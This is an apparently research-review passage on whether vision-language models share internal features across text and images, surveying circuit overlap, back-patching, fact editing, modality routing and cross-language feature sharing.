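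The 12% overlap may therefore exaggerate the separation at the query positions. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how much two text circuits overlap when they are found from different sets of prompts, which would show how much overlap to expect within a single modality. The evidence for separate processing is much stronger at the data positions, because the swap fails there.

A circuit can also depend on the particular pictures. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model recognises an object, the last token gets information directly from the visual tokens, whereas information about spatial relations first passes through the text tokens. When the task was to locate an object, the route depended on the dataset. Circuits that overlap little on one set of pictures may therefore overlap more on another.

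### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues next measured the cosine similarity between visual tokens and the tokens of the matching text. As with several other measures, it was highest in the later layers. By then, the query and answer positions have already read most of what they will use from the picture. *Back-patching* makes the later form of the visual tokens available sooner:

1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and save the activations of all visual tokens at a late layer.
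2. Run the model again on the same input. At an earlier layer, replace the visual tokens' activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the text tokens can read the late activations while there are still many layers left.
4. Repeat this with different pairs of layers, and with blocks of one, three or five neighbouring layers, and keep the setting with the highest accuracy.

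This needs no training. It raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment raised the average considerably. The mean gain over the other 14 combinations of model and task was about 3.7 points. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about pictures, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

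These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Nikankin and colleagues report the best of many layer settings and don't mention choosing the setting on separate pictures. Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might help whether or not they become more like text. To test this, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But text had less room to improve, since Qwen2-VL and Gemma, for example, already solved 99% of the typed calculations.

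Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because the activations moved too far from what the earlier layers normally receive. The drop in accuracy makes it unlikely that visual tokens simply benefit from as much processing as possible.

### Facts that a model can recall from a name but not from a picture

Back-patching helped least with factual recall, adding between 0.3 and 2.4 points. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied this task in 14 VLMs. They counted a question only if the model had first identified the person or thing in the picture, so a wrong answer meant that the model had recognised, say, a glacier but failed to recall its country. For comparison, they replaced the picture with the name and asked the underlying text-only model, or the VLM itself if there was no such model.

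Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse with pictures than their text-only models did with names. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its text-only model. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. An earlier comparison, *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024), also found that models answer less accurately from pictures than from names, even when they recognise the subject.

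The researchers then used attribution patching to find which layers mattered. When the text-only models recalled a fact, both the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the last token were important. When three LLaVA models recalled facts from pictures, only the middle to late layers at the last token were important. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers for pictures too.

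Venhoff and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP layers in Gemma-3-12B, while Nikankin and colleagues, who found almost no overlap at the data positions, compared individual heads and neurons. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Gemma could use the same early MLP layer for words and pictures but different neurons within it. Whether it has a "shared circuit" for facts therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the network.

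To test whether the missing early step causes the LLaVA models' errors, Venhoff and colleagues copied the text-only models' early MLP outputs for the name into the VLMs. On questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the VLM had not, this corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%. The first method had an advantage over random positions, because the researchers chose the position that they estimated would most favour the text-only model's answer.

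Asking the models to reason in words before answering raised Pixtral-Large's score on pictures from 56% to 71%, and its text-only model's score on names from 68% to 72%. Reasoning can help in several ways, but once a VLM has written the name, it can recall the fact as it would from any other text. So the VLM probably needs a way to get from the picture to the fact it already stores, rather than a second copy of the fact for pictures.

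### Counting objects without a word for the number

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, similarly found that counting learned in text did not carry over to images. They trained a small VLM to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model then counted 50 to 99 characters perfectly but miscounted every picture with 50 to 99 stones. A probe on the vision encoder's output could still detect the stones and recover the right number.

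The model still had some information about how many stones there were. In a separate task, it judged whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. Its training on this task had also stopped at 49 stones, but it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate number spaces for pictures and text, because the attention heads needed for the two kinds of counting didn't overlap in 74% of 6,400 examples. They found these heads by removing others one at a time until counting failed. This method identifies one sufficient set but not every head that could support counting, so redundancy could lower the overlap here too. The model's success at matching stones with characters also suggests that the two quantities have something in common. The link from a quantity to its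 number word clearly failed to carry over. Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar mismatch between the number a probe could recover and the number the model gave, but Pang and colleagues didn't compare its circuits.

### Editing a fact in text and checking it in pictures

If a model uses the same stored fact to write text and generate images, changing that fact through text should also change the images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,971 edits in three unified models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. Of these edits, 964 changed a visible attribute such as a colour or material, and 2,007 changed a relation such as a person's occupation or a building's location.

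One edit changes the model's completion of "The pattern on the plumage of the peacock is" from something like "iridescent eyed" to "floral". The editing methods treat an MLP as a lookup table, with the activations for "peacock" as the key and the MLP's output as the retrieved value. They calculate small changes to the MLP weights in five neighbouring layers so that the same key leads to "floral". The researchers made the edits one after another in the same model, so later edits could interfere with earlier ones.

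The text test measured whether the first token of the new answer had become the most likely continuation. In the image test, the prompt requested something like a studio photograph of a peacock, without mentioning the old or new pattern. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether the picture showed the new fact. In a second version of the image test, the edited model first wrote down facts about the subject, which became part of the image prompt.

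The table shows the results for PMET, one of the three editing methods.

| Model | New fact in the text test | New fact in the picture | New fact in the model's written reasoning | New fact in the picture after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |

BLIP3o-4B's 18.5% was the highest score for direct image generation with any method. This score may still overstate the effect of editing, because the researchers don't report how often the unedited models' pictures would have passed. Some new facts are also hard to show in a picture. Edits that changed who created something worked well in text but were among the least successful in images, since a picture rarely shows its subject's creator.

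The results don't show that the models store visual and verbal facts separately. The text test uses the same sentence as the edit, while the image prompt is worded quite differently. Even in text, success fell by roughly 70% when the researchers put the subject in a realistic setting, for example by asking about the peacock "in its natural habitat". An edit that often fails when the sentence is reworded would probably also fail on an image prompt, even if the model had only one store of facts.

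Separate storage is still plausible in these models because each has a separate image generator, and the edits don't change the generator's weights. The generator could have learned from pictures what peacocks look like, and it could draw the usual pattern unless the prompt clearly asks for another.

In Ovis-U1, a fixed matrix also reduces the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,536. It keeps about 35% of the squared length of the edit's change, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction. This loss may weaken the edit, but it can't be the main reason for the failures, because BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 have no such matrix and their pictures rarely showed the new fact either.

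The improvement after reasoning shows that an edited fact can affect the image through text. The generator and the language model may still store knowledge separately, since a generator unaffected by the edit could follow a prompt that mentions a floral peacock. Gao and colleagues could narrow down the explanations by giving the unedited models prompts that state each new fact. If those images were also wrong, the problem would be in drawing the fact rather than in storing or retrieving it. They could also repeat the edits in a model that uses the same weights to generate text and images, such as UniAR.

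### Remembering whether something came from the picture or the text

If a model merged text and images completely, it could not identify which of the two a piece of information came from. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 11 VLMs keep track of the source. They gave each model a picture with an unrelated caption, such as a photograph of pizzas and a sentence about people in a supermarket, and asked what was in the picture or what was in the caption.

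The *selectivity* score is the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share that came from the other. If 90% of a model's valid answers come from the requested source and 10% from the other, it scores 0.8. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while several smaller models often confused the sources.

A model could tell pictures from text by the markers in the prompt, such as special tokens around the picture and the word "Caption:" before the sentence. It could also use the tokens themselves, since a linear probe could tell visual tokens from caption tokens almost perfectly even before the first layer of the language model.

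To compare the cues, the researchers removed or swapped the markers in three of the best models. Selectivity fell but stayed above zero, even with the markers swapped. The models could still report what was in the picture, but did about as well as guessing on the caption. Removing the markers made little difference when the prompt called the sentence "text" instead of "caption", since any sentence is text, whereas only its place in the prompt makes it a caption.

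The models also add information from the markers to the tokens that the markers describe. Hua and colleagues saved the activations of the picture and caption tokens from a run with markers, then inserted them into a run without markers. This partly restored the models' ability to find the caption, so the caption tokens' own activations contained information about their source.

Such a label is compatible with shared meaning. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, one head could read the number for the bridge, whether it appears in text or in an image, while another head reads the number for the modality. The model would need both numbers to answer "Is there a bridge in the photograph?"

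There is some evidence that researchers can change the label in real models without changing the content. Hua and colleagues trained two vectors, one to add to the picture's markers and one to add to the caption's, to make the model answer from the wrong source. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this almost completely reversed selectivity in the early and middle layers. When asked about a caption on road signs, the model wrote "A of food on table", which fits the photograph. The broken grammar shows that the vectors disturbed more than the label, but the model could still report what was in the picture. This doesn't prove that text and images share features for food, because a model with separate features could keep the same kind of label.

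### What stays specific to one modality

The best evidence of separation is that a model uses different heads and neurons to process the picture itself than to process the text itself, and neither set can replace the other. The source label is inherently specific to one modality, and models need it to answer some questions.

A model can also fail to connect a picture to knowledge it learned through text. LLaVA can recognise a landmark without recalling its country, and a model that counts to 99 in text can fail to identify the same number of stones in a picture. These failures depend partly on training, since Gemma-3-12B recalls facts equally well from names and pictures. Editing a fact in text often fails to change the images a model generates, but that may be because the edits are too narrow.

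Spatial information is a less certain case, because the steering tests for left and right were inconclusive and researchers haven't tested the spatial features found in VLMs on written scenes.

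## How training affects the amount of sharing

A model trained on text and images together might share more features than a language model given a vision encoder later, but there are plausible arguments both ways. One reason to expect more sharing is that Gemma-3-12B, which learned from pictures during its original training, avoids LLaVA's trouble recalling facts from pictures.

Joint training lets every weight adjust to both modalities. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes it as sharing capacity throughout training, instead of aligning the modalities afterwards. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that attaching an encoder later forces visual signals into a space built for language. However, a large network can also lower its training loss by developing separate features for images and text, since predicting the next patch of sky and predicting the next word are quite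 different problems. Some developers encourage this by giving each modality its own parameters or experts, which stops the two from interfering with each other, and *From Pixels to Words* (2025) lists early-fusion models of this kind. A frozen language model can't develop separate features in this way.

### Early-fusion and adapter-based models compared

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compared two early-fusion models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models built from an already trained language model.

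| Model | Starting point | How it encodes pictures | Parameters | Generates images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Nothing | Tokens trained to rebuild pixels | 7 and 34 billion | Yes |
| Emu3 | Nothing | Tokens trained to rebuild pixels | 8 billion | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | 7 billion | No |
| Pixtral | Mistral Nemo 12B | Its own vision encoder | 12 billion | No |
| Janus | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP for understanding, a separate pathway for generation | 1.3 billion | Yes |
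| VILA-U | Llama-2-7B | Discrete tokens with language-aligned features | 7 billion | Yes |

Researchers ran 10,000 captioned photographs through six models and measured the cosine similarity between text and image representations at each layer. In Chameleon, the median similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer, so the text and image vectors were nearly at right angles. In Emu3, the median fell from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0 in the last, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. When the researchers grouped the vectors into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only text or only images, while the late layers of the other four models had mixed clusters.

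Joint training produced more separation by this measure, but the measure mainly captures the modality gap. Text and images can share features despite a large gap, as in the toy model with a two-number residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' test, pictures in Chameleon were still closer to their own captions than to other captions.

### A single token between the picture and the text

Serra and colleagues found that much of the information text tokens get about a picture passes through the *end-of-image token*, a marker that comes straight after the picture in the sequence. In layers 2 to 6 of the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, this marker received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image part of the prompt. Of the positions that received a lot of attention, only the marker held information about what the picture showed.

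The researchers then blocked text tokens from attending either to the marker or to all the image tokens before it. The table gives accuracy on questions about pictures (VQAv2) and caption scores on COCO (higher is better).

| Model | Attention blocked | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | To the marker | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| | To the image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
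| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | To the marker | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| | To the image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| | To the marker | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| | To the image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Chameleon depends heavily on the marker, Emu3 depends on it less, and LLaVA-OneVision hardly uses it. The paper states that blocking the marker did more damage than blocking the image tokens in both early-fusion models, but blocking the image tokens reduced Emu3's accuracy on questions more. LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero is suspicious, because a model that can't see the picture should still guess some yes-or-no questions correctly. The intervention probably disrupted its output more generally.

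Replacing the marker's activation can also change the model's output. When Serra and colleagues inserted the activation from a photograph of one animal into the run for another, the probabilities shifted to favour the inserted animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The replacement had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The experiment transfers information only between images, so it doesn't show whether the marker represents an animal in the same way as the animal's name. Inserting an activation derived from text would test that, and would be worthwhile because studies that examine only the image tokens could miss shared features at the marker.

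Fine-tuning can reduce a jointly trained model's dependence on this route, which Serra and colleagues call the *narrow gate*. They fine-tuned both early-fusion models on 15,000 examples while blocking attention to the marker. Afterwards, the models did nearly as well without the marker as with it.

### What else differs between these models

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other four models in training data, size and how they encode pictures, as well as in their starting point. Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no narrow gate, so generating images isn't enough to produce one. Only Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch, and only they use image tokens designed to rebuild pixels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two features. Serra and colleagues suggest that the two work together. The tokeniser could also matter by itself. In Zeng and colleagues' steering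 experiments, text and image directions were more alike in UniAR, whose image tokens are aligned with language, than in Emu3.5, whose tokens are trained to rebuild pixels.

Not all adapter-based models resemble LLaVA-OneVision. In the frozen Vicuna that Shukor and Cord studied, text and images stayed far apart in the residual stream. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes adapters of about 50 million parameters attached to frozen language models with up to 743 billion parameters. The visual tokens entered nearly at right angles to the text tokens and merged with them over the following layers. This kind of convergence doesn't require joint training, since the language models had never learned from images.

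*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* reports a better-controlled comparison, from a study of 457 models. The researchers trained early-fusion models and models with a separate vision encoder from scratch on the same mixture of data, at similar sizes (1.63 and 1.75 billion parameters in one comparison). The two designs reached about the same loss for the same amount of computation, though early fusion did slightly better in smaller models. After identical fine-tuning, early fusion averaged 47.6% on questions about pictures, and the separate-encoder design averaged 46.8%.

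That comparison isolates the encoder, but neither design starts from a finished language model. The researchers also compared training from scratch with training that began from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with pictures. These two models also differ in their total amount of training data. Both comparisons measure performance, which can be equal whether or not text and images share features. Applying Serra and colleagues' measurements to these models and testing steering transfer would show much more clearly how the training method affects sharing.

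### Experts that specialise by modality

*Mixture-of-experts* (MoE) models make it easy to observe whether text and image tokens go to different parts of the network. Each MoE layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that sends each token to one or a few of them. The MoE models in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* had eight experts per layer and sent each token to one. No rule assigned experts to text or images, so the router had to learn where to send each token.

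To measure specialisation, the researchers calculated the share $p_e$ of each expert's tokens that came from images, and averaged over the $E$ experts in a layer:

$$s = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(1-H(p_e)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An expert that receives equal numbers of text and image tokens contributes 0 to the average, and one that receives a single modality contributes 1. An expert that receives 90% image tokens contributes 0.53. The average was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in the last layers. This pattern fits the semantic hub hypothesis.

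Learned routing also gave better results than a fixed rule that sent image tokens to an image MLP and text tokens to a text MLP. Some sharing therefore seems useful, although the learned version had more experts available, which could explain part of its advantage.

Other models show different patterns across depth:

- *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) analyses a model with 256 experts per layer, trained on a trillion mixed tokens. Text experts dominate its early layers, and image experts and mixed experts become more common later. It uses SigLIP 2 as its vision encoder, so its visual tokens have already gone through a deep network.
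- *MoEMB* (2026) examines an embedding model in which the modalities use mostly different experts early on and increasingly the same ones in deeper layers. Pages of documents and plain text also take distinct routes.
- *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports a difference between image and text routing in every layer of every model it tests, at 0.2 to 0.5 bits on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

Experts also specialise by modality in adapter-based models, which are not trained jointly on text and images from scratch. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with equal numbers of image and text tokens. One large group of 462 experts drew at most 5% of its activations from text. Experts activated mostly by text were less specialised, and the largest group of them drew 60% to 65% of its activations from text.

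The router seems to respond more to the form of the input than to its meaning. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, image tokens went to image-only experts more often than chance, whether the picture was a photograph or a rendering of ASCII art. ASCII art supplied as text went to those experts at about the chance rate, more often than ordinary captions did. Shuffling the characters made the drawing unrecognisable but did not change the routing.

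A model with separate experts for images and text could still share features between them, because all experts read from the same residual stream and add their output to it. An image expert and a text expert could both add the direction for "bridge", much like the two attention heads in the toy model. Routing counts don't measure how much the model's answer depends on an expert.

### Whether visual training changes how a model processes text

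If training on images made a language model's features more general, it might also change how the model handles text alone. *A failure of Imagination* tests this with a task that is much easier to solve by looking at a picture. Each example is a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums from lines with exact coordinates, listed in random order. The model must count each kind of shape, either from the program or from the finished picture.

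The researchers compared two text-only models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with the VLMs built from them, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The VLMs did well when given the picture. When given the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models, even with worked examples or room to reason in words. The two models in each pair share an architecture and starting weights, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of visual training, though that training may also have included more text.

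Probing the models led to the same conclusion. The researchers ran only the programs through the models and trained linear probes to predict the number of each shape. They also tested how well a linear mapping could match the activations to DINOv2's vectors for the finished pictures. Both methods worked better on the trained models than on randomly initialised ones, but generally no better on the VLMs than on the text-only models. The matching test had the same result with ordinary photographs and captions. So learning to answer questions about pictures didn't make these models represent text more visually.

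Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that visual training can improve performance on text. They trained a 12-layer transformer on text puzzles such as "red circle, green triangle; the circle is item A, the triangle is item B; which item is red?" The training puzzles had at most eight objects, and the test puzzles had more. They then trained the same network on puzzles with pictures in place of the shape descriptions, and finally on a mixture of 20% picture puzzles and 80% text puzzles.

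| Training | Average accuracy on longer text puzzles |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens inserted | 57.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then both | 69.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then both, with meaningless tokens inserted | 83.6% |

A picture takes up many positions in the sequence, so visual training may have improved results by adapting the network to longer inputs. Training with meaningless tokens, which tests this explanation, produced 20 of the 32 points gained from visual training, so longer inputs could explain a good part of the improvement. But visual training still added 26 points when both networks had been trained with such tokens. The network architecture and the puzzle stayed the same, but the image-trained network also received more training.

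Buzeta and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in how the network connects "red" with "circle". After text training, it used *positional binding*, which records that "red" was in, say, the first pair and retrieves the shape from that position. This doesn't work for pictures, because their objects have no fixed order. The network then switched to *symbolic binding*, which matches the colour to its shape wherever they appear, and kept using it when text puzzles returned. The researchers identified the strategies by swapping activations between puzzles where the two predict different answers.

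They also tested released Qwen models on a longer puzzle about people, cities and foods, given entirely in text. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 39.9%, compared with 34.5% for Qwen2.5, and Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5%, compared with 48.2% for Qwen3. Qwen2-VL was no better than Qwen2. Unlike in the small-network experiment, the models in each pair may differ in how much text they trained on as well as in whether they trained on images.

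The two studies used models from the same Qwen2.5 family, and their results are compatible because a model can get better at matching items in a list without representing a written description as a picture. Visual training changed how the models processed text, but there was no sign that it gave text more visual features.

Training can produce shared features if it targets them directly. *A failure of Imagination* recorded Qwen2.5-VL's activations when the model was given both a program and its picture, then trained a copy to produce the same activations from the program alone. The copy was not trained to count shapes or given any answers, but it became better at counting them from programs, including programs more complex than those in its training.

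### Adapters trained to use text features

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* describes an adapter trained to produce visual tokens that a text dictionary can describe. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs all stay frozen. The training loss adds the SAEs' reconstruction error for visual tokens to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ for predicting text:

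$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{v}_\ell)-\mathbf{v}_\ell\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is a visual token after layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers with the constraint. The researchers trained adapters on the same data with and without the second term. Of the comparisons in this section, this one comes closest to varying only the training method.

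Without the constraint, visual tokens in Gemma fit the text dictionaries only in late layers, as Venhoff and colleagues had found. In Llama-3.1-8B, they didn't fit at any layer, so late convergence isn't a general rule. With the constraint, visual tokens fit the dictionaries from the first layer in both models. When DINOv2 was paired with the smaller Gemma model, the most active text features described something in the picture about three times as often with the constraint as without it. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell slightly in the smaller Gemma model and mostly rose in Llama.

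To test whether the language model uses these features, the researchers steered the visual tokens of 100 photographs. They subtracted a text feature such as "cat" at the patches that showed the object, or added the feature for a different object. A judge gave 2 points if only the object changed in the model's description, 1 if the model also invented other details, and 0 if the change failed.

| Encoder | Removing an object, without and with the constraint | Replacing an object, without and with the constraint |
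|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 / 1.43 | 0.06 / 1.46 |
| I-JEPA (also trained on images alone) | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.18 |

The constraint made a very large difference with DINOv2, whose visual tokens Krojer and colleagues had already found about as interpretable as CLIP's. With CLIP, it made steering slightly worse. CLIP's visual tokens often represent things elsewhere in the picture. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature was on that object only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. With CLIP, changing the patches that show a cat may therefore leave most of the information about the cat unchanged.

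Part of DINOv2's improvement could come from shorter visual tokens. The adapter can lower the reconstruction error by shortening these vectors, and a steering vector of a given length then changes them more. This could inflate the steering scores, but it wouldn't explain why the most active features fit the pictures better. Comparing the adapters at equal steering strengths relative to token length would settle whether the scores are inflated.

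Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, trained a new sparse encoder for both modalities, instead of using an existing text dictionary. They connected a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna and trained on captioned pictures. One part of their loss acts on individual entries in the sparse encoder. Let $C_{kj}$ be the correlation, across matching pictures and captions, between entry $k$'s response to the picture and entry $j$'s response to the caption. Apart from its weights, this part is

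$$\sum_k (1-C_{kk})^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} C_{kj}^2$$

The training objective rewards each entry for responding to matching pictures and captions together, and penalises correlations between different entries. Training therefore optimises for something like Lee and colleagues' co-activation correlation, so a high correlation afterwards is not evidence that DINOv2 and Vicuna had common features beforehand.

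The final component, the fusion module, combines the aligned visual representation with the original one, depending on the prompt. The researchers compared the full system with other adapters using the same frozen models and training captions, but the adapters also differed in structure and training stages.

| Adapter | Caption score on COCO | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|---|
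| Two-layer MLP, as in LLaVA-1.5 | 0.469 | 11.3% |
| InternVL's design | 0.511 | 13.8% |
| SAVERA without the fusion module | 0.501 | 13.7% |
| SAVERA without the shared sparse encoder | 0.538 | 12.2% |
| Full SAVERA | 0.562 | 9.1% |

The shared encoder helps, but alignment alone doesn't outperform InternVL's adapter. Shen and colleagues also found that adapting the visual representation to language made some visual information harder to recover. Scores fell from 76.1% with the original representation to 65.5% with the adapted one on a test of spatial relations, and from 66.6% to 59.8% on object recognition. Visual tokens can thus lose detail when they are made more like text, which would explain why the system worked best when it kept the original representation alongside the aligned one.

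## Features shared across languages as a comparison

A 12% overlap between text and image circuits is hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect from two inputs that mean the same thing. Translations provide a benchmark because almost any text can be translated with little loss of meaning, whereas a caption leaves out most of a picture. Researchers have also measured feature sharing more thoroughly between languages than between text and images.

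### From an English detour to shared grammar

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) tested whether Llama-2 goes through English when it translates between two other languages. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower). The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could use the logit lens to compare the probabilities of each Chinese word and its English translation at every layer.

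In the largest model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues doubt that Llama-2 translates into English first, although this looks as if it does. Most of each vector in the middle layers was at right angles to the vocabulary's vectors, so the logit lens missed most of the vector's content. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because about 90% of the training text was English. Wu and colleagues later based their semantic hub hypothesis partly on this idea.

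Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts shared across languages in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. In each language, they trained probes for grammatical properties such as plural number and past tense, then found the 32 autoencoder features that influenced each probe most.

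Up to half of these features for a given property were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The shared features for two different properties overlapped by only 14% on average.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages and tested the probes again. Average performance in Llama-3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced performance almost as much, to 64%, so a small group of features accounts for most of what the probes detect.

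This shows only what the probes depend on. To test whether Llama-3 uses the same features, the researchers clamped single features while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Clamping one feature was often enough to change a singular to a plural, for example, and usually left the other properties unchanged. But some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translations.

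### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a dictionary whose 30 million features replace the neurons of the model's MLPs. This let them graph how the features influence each other and the answer, then prune the graph to the most important features.

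The three graphs are much the same. In all three, features for smallness and for antonyms, which are active in many languages, lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt, and the two sets together produce "large", "grand" or "大".

Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. So the circuits researchers extract can differ a lot even when a model does the same simple task in different languages. The low overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the query positions is therefore weak evidence that models process text and images separately there.

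The graphs describe a simplified copy of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues also changed features in the model itself:

| Part of the task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppress the antonym features and add synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Replace the features for small size with features for heat from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
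| Language | Replace the early features that detect the language | The same answer in another language |

The answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as they were on the original English prompt. This threshold was similar in all three languages, so features found in English worked about as well in Chinese as in English.

These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found that English has a special status in Haiku. The multilingual features for largeness often promote the English word directly, whereas output in other languages depends more on additional features for saying a word in that language.

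### Counting the shared features

To find out how general this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and layer, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. They measured the overlap between two versions' features as intersection over union (IoU), which is 25% if each version activates 1,000 features and 400 of them are the same. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

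Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

The comparison covers only two models, so its evidence about scale is suggestive. Each model also needs its own dictionary. If Haiku's was larger, it may have split more concepts into separate features for each language, so the comparison would tend to understate Haiku's advantage.

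Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, reported that the measured overlap also increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might give features more chances to be active by accident. To test this, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with the corresponding sentences in their French translations. Overlap was higher for the last sentences, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated texts, overlap was lower for the last sentences than for the first. Both results suggest that the model represents meaning more fully once it has read more context. A count based on short captions could therefore underestimate how many features text and images share.

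### When a model settles on a language

Features specific to one language are also common. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a learned dictionary. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished one language from the others, and their number peaked sharply in the final layers. Tens of neurons, mostly in the early and middle layers, responded to the word in the question or the quality it describes, such as temperature, regardless of language. No single neuron controlled the output language.

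In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) mapped the layers at which the language and the content of an answer become available. They chose texts that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful translation of a different text. If both vectors have the same effect, the effect can't come from the content.

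In Gemma 3 4B, both vectors switched the output to English equally well at layer 16. From layer 17, the matching vector also carried content. This was clearest on multiple-choice questions about a passage, where patching in the vector from a language in which the model had answered correctly raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a vector from a different question, accuracy stayed around 26%. The order was the same in two other models:

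| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

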